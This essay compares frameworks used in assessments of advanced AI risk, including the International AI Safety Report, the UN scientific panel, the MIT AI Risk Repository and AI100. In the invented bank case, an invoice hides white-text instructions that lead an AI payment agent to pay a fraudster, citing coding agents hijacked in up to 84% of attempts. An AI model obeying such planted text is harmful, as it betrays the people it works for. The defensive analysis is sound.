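# How assessments of advanced AI organise its trajectory and main risks

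## What an assessment framework for advanced AI does

An assessment of advanced artificial intelligence is a document in which scientists, officials or companies set out what the technology can do, how people use it and what damage it may cause. Its readers are mostly policymakers, who have to write rules and spend money before anyone knows how the technology will develop. No team can cover the whole subject, so the writers need an assessment framework, a set of questions and categories for deciding what to include, where to put it and how to weigh it. Two teams that read the same studies under different frameworks will list different dangers, and officials who rely on those lists will choose different remedies.

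Several bodies now publish assessments or material for them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a research review that governments initiated at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists and experts, which published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner institutions keep a public database of AI risks, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has drawn up scenarios of AI progress to 2030. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI systems' test scores, and METR, also a research organisation, measures how long a task the systems can finish on their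 own. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess certain uses of AI before putting them on the market, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers voluntary guidance on such assessments. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*. Twelve AI developers also published or updated frameworks for their own models in 2025.

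### The basic terms

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. A model is the trained program, and a system combines one or more models with the interface and tools that make them usable. The term covers a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and describes photographs, but not a program that only plays chess. Bengio and colleagues use it broadly enough to include models that predict the structure of proteins and other molecules, because researchers can adapt them to many different jobs in biology. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, along with the systems that developers build on it, so what counts as frontier AI keeps changing.

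An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps, using tools, with little human supervision. An agent may delete a file or send money before anyone catches its mistake, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

Harm is damage that occurs, while risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply the two. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10 million both give an expected loss of £10,000. But a small firm might survive the first loss and not the second, which is one reason assessors rarely rely on expected loss alone.

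A trend is an observable change in one direction over time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reproduces two well-known ones. Epoch AI combines roughly 40 standardised tests, or benchmarks, into a single index, and the best score on it rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. METR's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the software and research tasks an agent can complete alone by how long a human expert would need for them. It doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since.

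The trajectory of AI is the path of its capabilities, its use and its effects on society over time, so a trend in capability alone does not determine it. The panel describes a sequence that runs from the technology to access, then to adoption by firms, then to uneven spread across sectors and countries, and finally to economic outcomes, with room for variation at every step. It cites one study in which American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, and another that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The two are only loosely comparable, because they are separate studies and the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, but together they make it hard to believe that capability alone determines what happens to jobs.

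### Four jobs

Whoever designs a framework must first decide what to include. Slattery and colleagues are unusually open about how they did this. They retrieved 17,288 articles, used machine learning to judge when to stop screening, added experts' suggestions, and ended with 74 documents that together listed 1,725 risks. When sorting the entries by cause, they discarded 87 that did not meet their definition of a risk, such as an entry in an older taxonomy that read "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation would do harm. A database compiled from existing lists also inherits their gaps. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. Those percentages show how often frameworks included a subject, not how much it matters.

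The framework then has to sort each risk into a category. Authors' own terms are unreliable for this because the same word can refer to different risks. For example, "privacy" may mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government watches its citizens. Slattery and colleagues therefore classify each risk twice, by its cause and by the area of life it damages. Even so, when they asked whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, 21% of the coded entries went under "other", because the source either described an interaction between the two or left the cause unclear.

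Classifying a risk is a separate step from judging how much it matters. Irigoyen and colleagues separate the identification of risks from their analysis, and assessors estimate likelihood and severity only in the analysis. Lawmakers often weigh risks more coarsely, by sorting AI systems into tiers. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, places heavy duties on high-risk uses such as medical diagnostics, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and leaves spam filters largely unregulated. Canada's federal government requires officials to answer 51 questions about the risks of an automated decision system, and 34 about mitigation, before they launch it. The resulting score puts the system on one of four levels, and the top level requires outside peer review and yearly recertification. Schemes like these determine who owes which duties, but they don't estimate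 how many people a high-risk system will hurt in a year.

Updating is the job that authors most often neglect. Slattery and colleagues found that few taxonomies describe how to revise them. Their own is an exception, and it grew from 65 source frameworks in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025) to 74 in the March 2026 version. The UN panel plans annual reports, with shorter thematic briefs between them, but a year may be too long for measures that change quickly. If METR's measure keeps doubling every 4.6 months, the length of the tasks an agent can complete will grow about sixfold between one annual report and the next. This is part of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late for action to work.

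### One payment, five frames

An invented case shows how much turns on where an item goes. A bank lets an AI agent approve suppliers' invoices of up to £50,000. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and releases the money. A fraudster sends an invoice that contains, in white letters on a white page, an instruction to treat the supplier's new account number as already verified. The agent complies, and the bank discovers the loss when the real supplier asks for payment. The trick is not far-fetched. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material that the agents read. (That is a maximum, and for a different kind of agent, so it proves only that the weakness exists.)

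Sorted by cause, the case is malicious use, because a person set out to do damage. The remedy is then to trace the account, warn other banks and prosecute the fraudster. The classification is imperfect, because the agent also acted against the intentions of the bank that ran it, as it would in a malfunction. An analyst who didn't know about the fraudster would have classified the case as a malfunction and called an engineer.

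Classified by sector, the case belongs to finance, and so to the banking supervisor. Supervisors can already require a telephone call to the supplier whenever account details change, and they can rule on who bears the loss from payment fraud. However, not every sectoral scheme has a category for the case. The UN panel's seven domains include economic implications and security but not finance as such, and the panel names financial markets only as a possible topic for a later brief.

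Someone who judges AI by capability will care less about who sent the invoice than about whether the agent can tell its employer's instructions from text in a stranger's document. If it can't, the bank should test it on thousands of doctored invoices and withhold the authority to pay until it passes. Even then, a pass may not show how the agent will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

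Now suppose the bank rents its model from a large developer, and most of its competitors rent the same one. In terms of power, the problem is that these banks depend on one supplier. An invoice that fools one bank will probably fool the others, and none of them can repair the model themselves. This is plausible because, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the three largest firms have over 60% of the market for foundation models (general-purpose models on which other firms build) supplied through online interfaces. The remedies, which take years and would not have prevented this payment, are a second supplier, a contractual right to audit the first, and perhaps competition policy.

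Control, the last category, concerns oversight, or who could have stopped the transfer and whether they had time. A bank focused on control will hold the first payment to any new account for a day, keep the power to reverse it, and name a person who may suspend the agent. The panel is sceptical of going further and having someone approve every invoice, because a reviewer at every step does not automatically improve outcomes. It would rather assign people to tasks that are highly uncertain or depend heavily on context.

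All of these classifications are defensible. Because money is limited, banks and regulators have to choose where to start, and they tend to start with the remedy that fits their own categories. The domain taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues has separate entries for fraud, security weaknesses in AI systems, overreliance on AI and the centralisation of power, and a conscientious coder could justify any of the four. Statistical totals by category therefore depend on coders' habits as well as on events.

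### Lists, measurements, scenarios and causal models

Whichever frame they use, assessors can produce quite different things. One is a taxonomy, a sorted list of risks. The bank's risk officer can use it to check whether she has overlooked a kind of danger, and two regulators can use it to make sure they mean the same thing. But the officer cannot learn from it how often fraudsters succeed or which remedy to buy. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, reviews whether existing frameworks lead on to measurement or stop at cataloguing risks. It describes the MIT database as "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", and treats this limit as a trade-off for comprehensiveness, which seems fair.

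An indicator set consists of measured series, such as Epoch's index and METR's time horizon. It is well suited to questions about pace and direction but poorly suited to questions about causes. If the bank counts the doctored invoices that its agent pays each month and the number goes up, the bank cannot tell from the count alone whether the agent has become worse or the fraudsters better. Indicators also become less useful over time. Once leading models score almost perfectly on a benchmark, it can no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

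A scenario set is a group of coherent accounts of possible futures, which planners use to test their plans. The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030 range from stagnation to accelerating progress. The bank can use them to check whether its plan to rely on human reviewers would still work if agents came to handle ten times as many invoices. The scenarios are not predictions, so the bank cannot use them to decide which future to expect. "Scenario" also has a second meaning in this field. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events that leads from a single hazard (a potential source of harm) to one concrete harm. The fraudster's invoice is a scenario in this second sense.

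A causal model describes chains of this kind, stating what leads to what and, where possible, how often. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers used fault trees, which start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start with an initial mishap and branch forwards at each point where a safeguard may hold or fail.

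An event tree for the bank might look like this, with invented numbers. Fraudsters send 200 doctored invoices a year, and half get past the mail filter. The agent obeys the hidden text in 10 of the remaining 100. Human reviewers miss 2 of those 10, and each successful fraud loses the bank £40,000, so the expected loss is £80,000 a year. The officer can use the tree to compare remedies, which she couldn't do with a list. Halving the number of invoices that get past the filter would save £40,000 a year, and so would halving the share of frauds that reviewers miss, so she should buy whichever improvement is cheaper.

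The weak point in the first estimate is its assumption that reviewers miss one in five frauds, as they do when working unaided, even after seeing the agent's approval on the file. If that approval makes them relax and miss three in five, 6 frauds succeed and the loss is £240,000, three times the first estimate. An analyst can represent this dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on the state of those that feed into it. She can also use the network to revise the estimate with new evidence, such as a test of the agent or a real fraud. But she has to supply many more numbers, and Jackson and colleagues note how hard it is to get well-calibrated ones from experts.

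Their paper concerns catastrophes, chiefly AI-enabled attacks with cyber, biological or chemical weapons, and the difficulties are much greater there than in a bank. Nuclear engineers could list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings. The EU's code of practice nevertheless calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risk. (In EU law, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models; Bengio and colleagues use it for harm that arises from AI's wide use across society.) The code does not define "state of the art", and according to Jackson and colleagues there is no consensus on what it is.

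Risk modelling has no universally accepted definition, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the pathways to harm without trying to put representative numbers on them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to quantify risks, but describes the space of risks as too vast to model in full. It therefore models a limited set of chains of events, chosen partly with the help of established taxonomies, so the calculation can easily miss a danger outside that set.

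## Who writes the main assessments and what their mandates leave out

Some of the groups that write the largest assessments of AI work under a mandate, an instruction that sets up a body and limits what it may study, so their assessments may leave out dangers that fall outside those limits. Four broad assessments of AI appeared in 2026. The UN panel wrote one under a General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Bengio and colleagues wrote the second International AI Safety Report. The One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), a Stanford University project, published its third report on 10 November, which *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises. In the same month, the World Internet Conference's committee on AI published Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*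 (2026).

| Assessment | Authors | Who settles the text | Guiding questions | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 40 members; the Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The members, by broad consensus | No fixed set | Civilian AI only |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 writers under a chair; states nominate advisers | The writing team | Three | General-purpose AI, and risks at the frontier of its capabilities |
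| AI100 | A new study panel every five years; a standing committee recruits it | The study panel | Twelve, the same each time | AI in general, including military uses |
| World Internet Conference | Two co-leads, a writing group and outside contributors | The writing group | Four | Frontier AI outside military settings |

### How the authors get their places

The Secretary-General publishes an open call for members of the UN panel, with criteria, and recommends 40 people to the General Assembly, which appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. According to the Inquirer, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and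 the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from companies, governments, universities, civil society and international organisations. The resolution addresses possible conflicts of interest by requiring candidates to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so after their appointment.

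States have less influence over who writes the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative to an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback but does not write the text. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute to which Bengio belongs, provide the secretariat. The reviewers also include eighteen companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build the kind of system the report assesses.

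A standing committee of academics and other specialists frames the questions for AI100 and recruits its study panel. The committee's members come from computer science, sociology, ethics and economics. According to the project's website, AI100 grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that met in 2008 and 2009 and raised questions too large for one study. Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme instead, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. The computer scientist Mike Wooldridge chairs the 2026 panel, according to Stanford HAI, the university institute that runs the project.

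Zeng Yi of Renmin University in China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge in Britain led the World Internet Conference's report. Its contributors include the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution, a UNESCO regional office and the organisation Smart Africa. However, the list combines people who supplied content with people who only commented. The writing group has 11 people, all from Renmin University, Zeng's Beijing institute, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself, and does not include Ó hÉigeartaigh. The contributor list is good evidence of international consultation, but weak evidence that contributors outside China shaped the wording.

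The four groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed the Safety Report informally, and Malcolm Murray, who led one of its chapters, contributed to the World Internet Conference's report. This overlap is not improper, because the field is small and the same people know the evidence. But it means that the same warning in three of these reports does not amount to three independent opinions.

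Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center comparison, cited by the AI100 panel, in which 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew's experts are not the people who wrote the four assessments, so the gap cannot show which way any of the assessments leans. But it suggests that a panel can be balanced by country and gender and still not represent the public's expectations. The AI100 panel concludes that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI.

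### Who has the last word

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes on the basis of "broad consensus". In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the panel explains that no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer doesn't identify the disputed points, so readers cannot tell from it whether all 40 members accept a given sentence or several would have removed it. On the day the members were appointed, Britain's representative at the UN had urged them to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those rules.

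The Safety Report needs no such consensus. Its writers adopt reviewers' comments where they think it appropriate, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility. If a government's nominee thinks the chapter on loss of control is alarmist, the nominee can send comments, but the writers can decline them. On the UN panel, someone with the same opinion would be one of the authors, and the others would have to either soften the passage or publish it knowing that a colleague disagrees. The Safety Report's procedure makes it easier to publish a blunt finding, but the UN panel's gives a published finding more weight because its authors come from so many countries. Nominating an adviser to the Safety Report does not mean a government accepts its conclusions, as the disclaimer makes explicit.

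Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly state that the conclusions are the writing group's scholarly interpretations and do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

The four also differ in how close they come to giving advice. The General Assembly wants the UN panel's report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues likewise make no specific policy recommendations. Avoiding advice is hard, though. The UN panel writes that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures such as codes of ethics and technical standards. It also calls a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Neither remark binds any state, but the second favours the organisation that created the panel.

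Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh openly propose that countries make their safety evaluations comparable, check whether developers keep their commitments and report incidents jointly. They also make proposals on AI agents, open models and help for countries with less expertise. AI100 falls in between. According to Infobae, the AI100 panel asks people to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision rather than as fate. The newspaper's reporter calls this the most political recommendation in the document.

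### What they ask

The General Assembly gave the UN panel three subjects, the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but no list of questions, so the panel had to choose what to address. The panel says its preliminary report covers some of the most pressing matters but not the full range. The report divides its findings into seven domains.

Bengio and colleagues ask three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage those risks. They acknowledge benefits in health care, science and education, but their questions don't require them to estimate those benefits. A reader who wants to know whether the benefits of a particular use outweigh its dangers will need another source. The UN panel's mandate covers both opportunities and risks.

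The World Internet Conference's first question, which resembles the Safety Report's, is how capabilities and applications are developing and what new risks they create. The second is how severe the main risks are and which should come first. The third is what governments and companies have already done, and the fourth is how they could work together better. To answer the third, the writing group examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026, using 22 indicators. It found that most of the countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, checking compliance and accountability. The group warns against reading this as a ranking of countries. Relying on public information also biases the results, because a government that publishes its arrangements will look better prepared than one that keeps equally good arrangements to itself.

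AI100 is the assessment designed for comparison over time. Each new panel answers the same twelve questions and compares its answers with the previous panel's, so readers can see when a verdict has changed without wondering whether the question changed too. According to Smith, the 2026 panel concluded that military AI had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts, and that risks which had once looked like pure science fiction were now emerging.

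Readers can't tell why AI100's assessment of military AI changed between 2021 and 2026, because both the technology and the panel changed. A panel with more defence specialists might have taken military AI more seriously in 2021, before the conflicts that the 2026 panel had in view. Survey researchers deal with a similar problem by questioning some of the same respondents again, and AI100 could ask a few members of the old panel to answer alongside the new one.

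Measurements are easier to compare than verdicts if researchers repeat the method. Infobae reports that the AI100 panel cites Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the job. In June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less affected work. Researchers can repeat this calculation in 2031. The UN panel's figure for a similar group was roughly 15%, but the difference does not necessarily mean that the gap widened between July and November, because the two figures may cover different periods or rest on different methods.

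Five years is also a long interval for this subject, since even a yearly report may lag behind METR's time horizon. Much of the change that the standing questions are meant to record takes place before they are next answered.

### What the Safety Report no longer covers

The Safety Report cannot offer the same continuity, because its scope changed between the first edition and the second. The 2026 edition has chapters on eight risks:

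- AI-generated content and criminal activity
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- reliability problems
- loss of control
- effects on the labour market
- risks to human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Neither the footnote nor the headings for the eight risks mention market concentration. However, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the 2026 edition reviews concentration of power.

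After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It argues that careful analysis is especially useful there because so much is uncertain. The narrower scope is also meant to complement assessments that deal with broader concerns, such as the UN panel's.

The report's "emerging" risks include some that have already caused documented harm. To qualify, a risk must arise from the most capable systems, but this test doesn't separate the topics cleanly. The report includes fraud, even though a criminal can clone a voice without the best model on the market. It leaves out environmental impacts, despite the large amounts of electricity and water used in building ever larger data centres for frontier models. The division of labour with the UN panel explains the list better than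 the definition does.

That division was risky, because Bengio and colleagues published their report in early February 2026 and the General Assembly did not appoint the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI until 12 February. The panel's own report has since taken up much of what they left out. It discusses surveillance, the right to privacy, and the ways in which models exclude or discriminate against many communities. Part of a chapter covers the environment, where the panel notes that nobody yet measures AI's environmental effects in a standard way, and it plans a separate brief on the subject. Neither report lists copyright as a heading in its contents. The panel will publish its next annual report in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, and that report will be a better test of whether the division worked.

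Until then, anyone comparing the two editions of the Safety Report should treat the absence of a privacy chapter in 2026 as an editorial decision, not as evidence that the danger to privacy has shrunk.

### The military exclusion

The UN panel is not allowed to examine military AI, a limit that became stricter as the resolution was negotiated. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the commitments in an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied the phrase to the focus of the resolution itself. By 17 July 2025 the text also restricted the panel's activities to non-military AI, and the General Assembly kept that wording. The restriction is in the preamble rather than the numbered decisions, but the panel treats it as an explicit limit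 on its work.

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* addresses military AI separately and leaves out civilian AI. General-purpose models do not fit neatly into this division because both hospitals and armies can use them.

The exclusion is hardest to apply to chemical and biological weapons. The UN panel takes it to cover malicious use of chemical and biological technologies "to the extent that they concern" the military domain. The risk is therefore within the panel's mandate if a member of an extremist sect asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but not if someone working in an army laboratory asks the same model the same question, even though the answer and the pathogen may be identical. It is unclear whether the mandate covers some other cases, such as a state that secretly equips an armed group, or a theft from a military programme.

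Even within its mandate, the panel lists misuse by non-state actors among seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that studies show AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to an intentionally created pandemic, remain poorly understood. More experiments could reduce the uncertainty about non-state actors, but only the General Assembly can let the panel study states' military programmes.

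The Safety Report is not bound by the resolution, and it devotes a full section to biological and chemical risks. It finds that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That evidence also concerns novices, so it does little to fill the gap on states left by the UN panel's mandate.

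Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call military AI an important part of AI safety governance but exclude it because of their research focus. AI100 covers it, and Stanford HAI (2026) advertised the new report as ranging "from battlefield targeting to synthetic media". A defence ministry that read only the assessments from the UN panel and the World Internet Conference could wrongly infer that these two international groups worry less about military AI than civilian AI.

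### Which states objected

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. When the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote, according to the UN press summary *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

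The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the same of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer also quotes her as refusing to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and as objecting to a "nontransparent" selection.

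The American objection is weak when applied to the panel's own powers, because the panel cannot regulate anything or even prescribe policy. It is stronger when applied to what happens to the panel's findings afterwards. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and before a later review of the Global Digital Compact, the chairs of the second Dialogue will hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. A state that wants no international rules has some reason to resist the scientific work that would inform them. The American position is still odd, because it tells the UN to concentrate on peace and security while objecting to a panel that is not allowed to study military AI.

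As for transparency, the resolution set out the selection criteria and required a public call for candidates. But the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so a state could not reject one person without opposing the whole list or abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the member Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person's close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

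Most of the replies defended the panel without taking up the American argument in detail. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the vote and asked that developing countries have a fair part in governing AI. The EU's members and several other states called on the panel to uphold its independence, saying that its legitimacy would depend on this. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. His argument addresses a real imbalance, because most countries, unlike the United States, can't draw on their own laboratories and companies for advice about frontier AI.

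The United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, as Bengio confirmed, although it had commented on earlier drafts and its Department of Commerce had appeared on the 2025 edition. It is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers. Its reasons for declining are unclear. Bengio responded that the wider the international consensus, the better. Several American researchers still helped to write the Safety Report, and two Americans sit on the UN panel.

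The terms of the UN panel's members run until February 2029, but the General Assembly can decide before then whether to continue the panel's mandate, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in 2027.

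## Sorting risks by how the harm comes about

One way to sort the dangers of AI is by cause, which means asking who or what acted, whether anyone intended the harm, and when it arose. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend doses of a blood thinner, and a patient gets ten times the right amount because the system misread a decimal point. The system made the error, nobody intended the overdose, and it happened after deployment, when the hospital was already using the system. The hospital should test the system better and have a pharmacist check unusual doses. Suppose instead that a resentful employee of the developer had slipped false dosing records into the training data. The patient gets the same overdose, but a person caused it on purpose, by acting before deployment. The pharmacist would still help, but the developer also has to control who can change its training data, and the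 police can look for the person responsible.

Two possible answers to each question would give eight combinations, but some harms do not fit neatly into one of them. The nurse who gave the injection also acted, and in the second version an analyst could date the harm from the false records or from the overdose. Slattery and colleagues, who ask the same three questions about each entry in the MIT database, therefore allow "other" as an answer to each, which raises the number of combinations to 27.

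Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, a company that sells a chatbot knowing it will make some users dependent causes the dependence intentionally, even if its managers would prefer that nobody became dependent. An AI system can also cause harm intentionally in this sense, and people classifying the risk don't have to decide whether the system wants anything.

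### Three classes and eight risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the eight risks in the 2026 Safety Report into three classes, mainly by who acted and with what intention, and not by timing. Malicious use is when a person deliberately uses AI to do damage. A malfunction is when a system fails or acts against the intentions of its users or developers. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across the economy and society, and can cause harm even when nobody intends it and every system works properly.

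| Class | Risk | State of the evidence before December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments; real-world use is not yet widespread |
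| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software; criminals and state-linked groups use AI |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions; it is hard to assess how far material barriers still stop attackers |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Models invent information, write flawed code and give misleading advice |
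| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | No effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs such as writing |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | Reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking; a small share of people who use AI companions show increased loneliness |

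The classes are useful because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Suppose an advertising agency stops hiring junior copywriters because a chatbot writes acceptable copy. No one has broken the law and the chatbot works, so there is nobody to prosecute and no fault to repair. More thorough testing would make the chatbot more reliable, which might well put more junior copywriters out of work.

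The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Bengio and colleagues include "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, under human autonomy. But misplaced trust does the most harm when the output is wrong, which is a reliability failure. If the hospital's pharmacist approves the tenfold dose because the system is usually right, the overdose has a cause in each class.

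The name of the third class is also easy to confuse with "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, which depends on how much damage a model could do, not on how the damage comes about. A model that could help a terrorist start a pandemic poses a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would call it a risk of malicious use. They would count the loss of junior jobs as systemic, though it may come from thousands of firms each using a modest model that couldn't do large-scale harm by itself. A compliance officer who prepared for her duties under the Act by reading only the Safety Report's pages on systemic risks would read about jobs and autonomy but not about pandemics.

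Researchers use "systemic risk" more broadly still. Irigoyen and colleagues reproduce Uuk and colleagues' list of 13 categories, which includes warfare, discrimination, the environment and harms to non-humans. Comparing two documents on systemic risk therefore requires first checking how each defines the term.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea that AI can cause harm without a culprit or a fault is older than the Safety Report. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) took it up in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, when analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. They objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policymakers who look only there will write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish offenders, but they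 will overlook whatever made the misuse or the accident likely.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective, in which the analyst asks how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives affect the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the timetables interlocked so closely that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. Historians still debate this interpretation, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

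Their modern example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to track an enemy's missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its own might escalate early in a crisis, even if the fighting itself involved no AI.

To tell the perspectives apart in practice, the two authors also suggest imagining a change in one person's behaviour. In a misuse case, taking away the criminal's motive or access would greatly reduce the risk. In an accident case, a more careful engineer would greatly reduce it. In a structural case, the risk would stay roughly the same, because someone else in the same position would have done the same thing.

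They apply the structural perspective to a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

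Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineering alone would not have been enough, and that regulation and legal liability have to change the incentives. But the case fits their scheme less well than they acknowledge. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim, so by their own test this crash was an accident. The likelihood of some such crash was structural, because the next engineer would have faced the same pressure. An analyst can therefore consistently classify one death as an accident and the pattern behind it as structural, provided she says which she is classifying.

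Later writers have found it hard to set the boundaries of this category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structural risks as overlapping with accidents and misuse. According to the post, the term could be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would then be vague. Incentives contribute to most accidents, so the label could end up covering almost everything.

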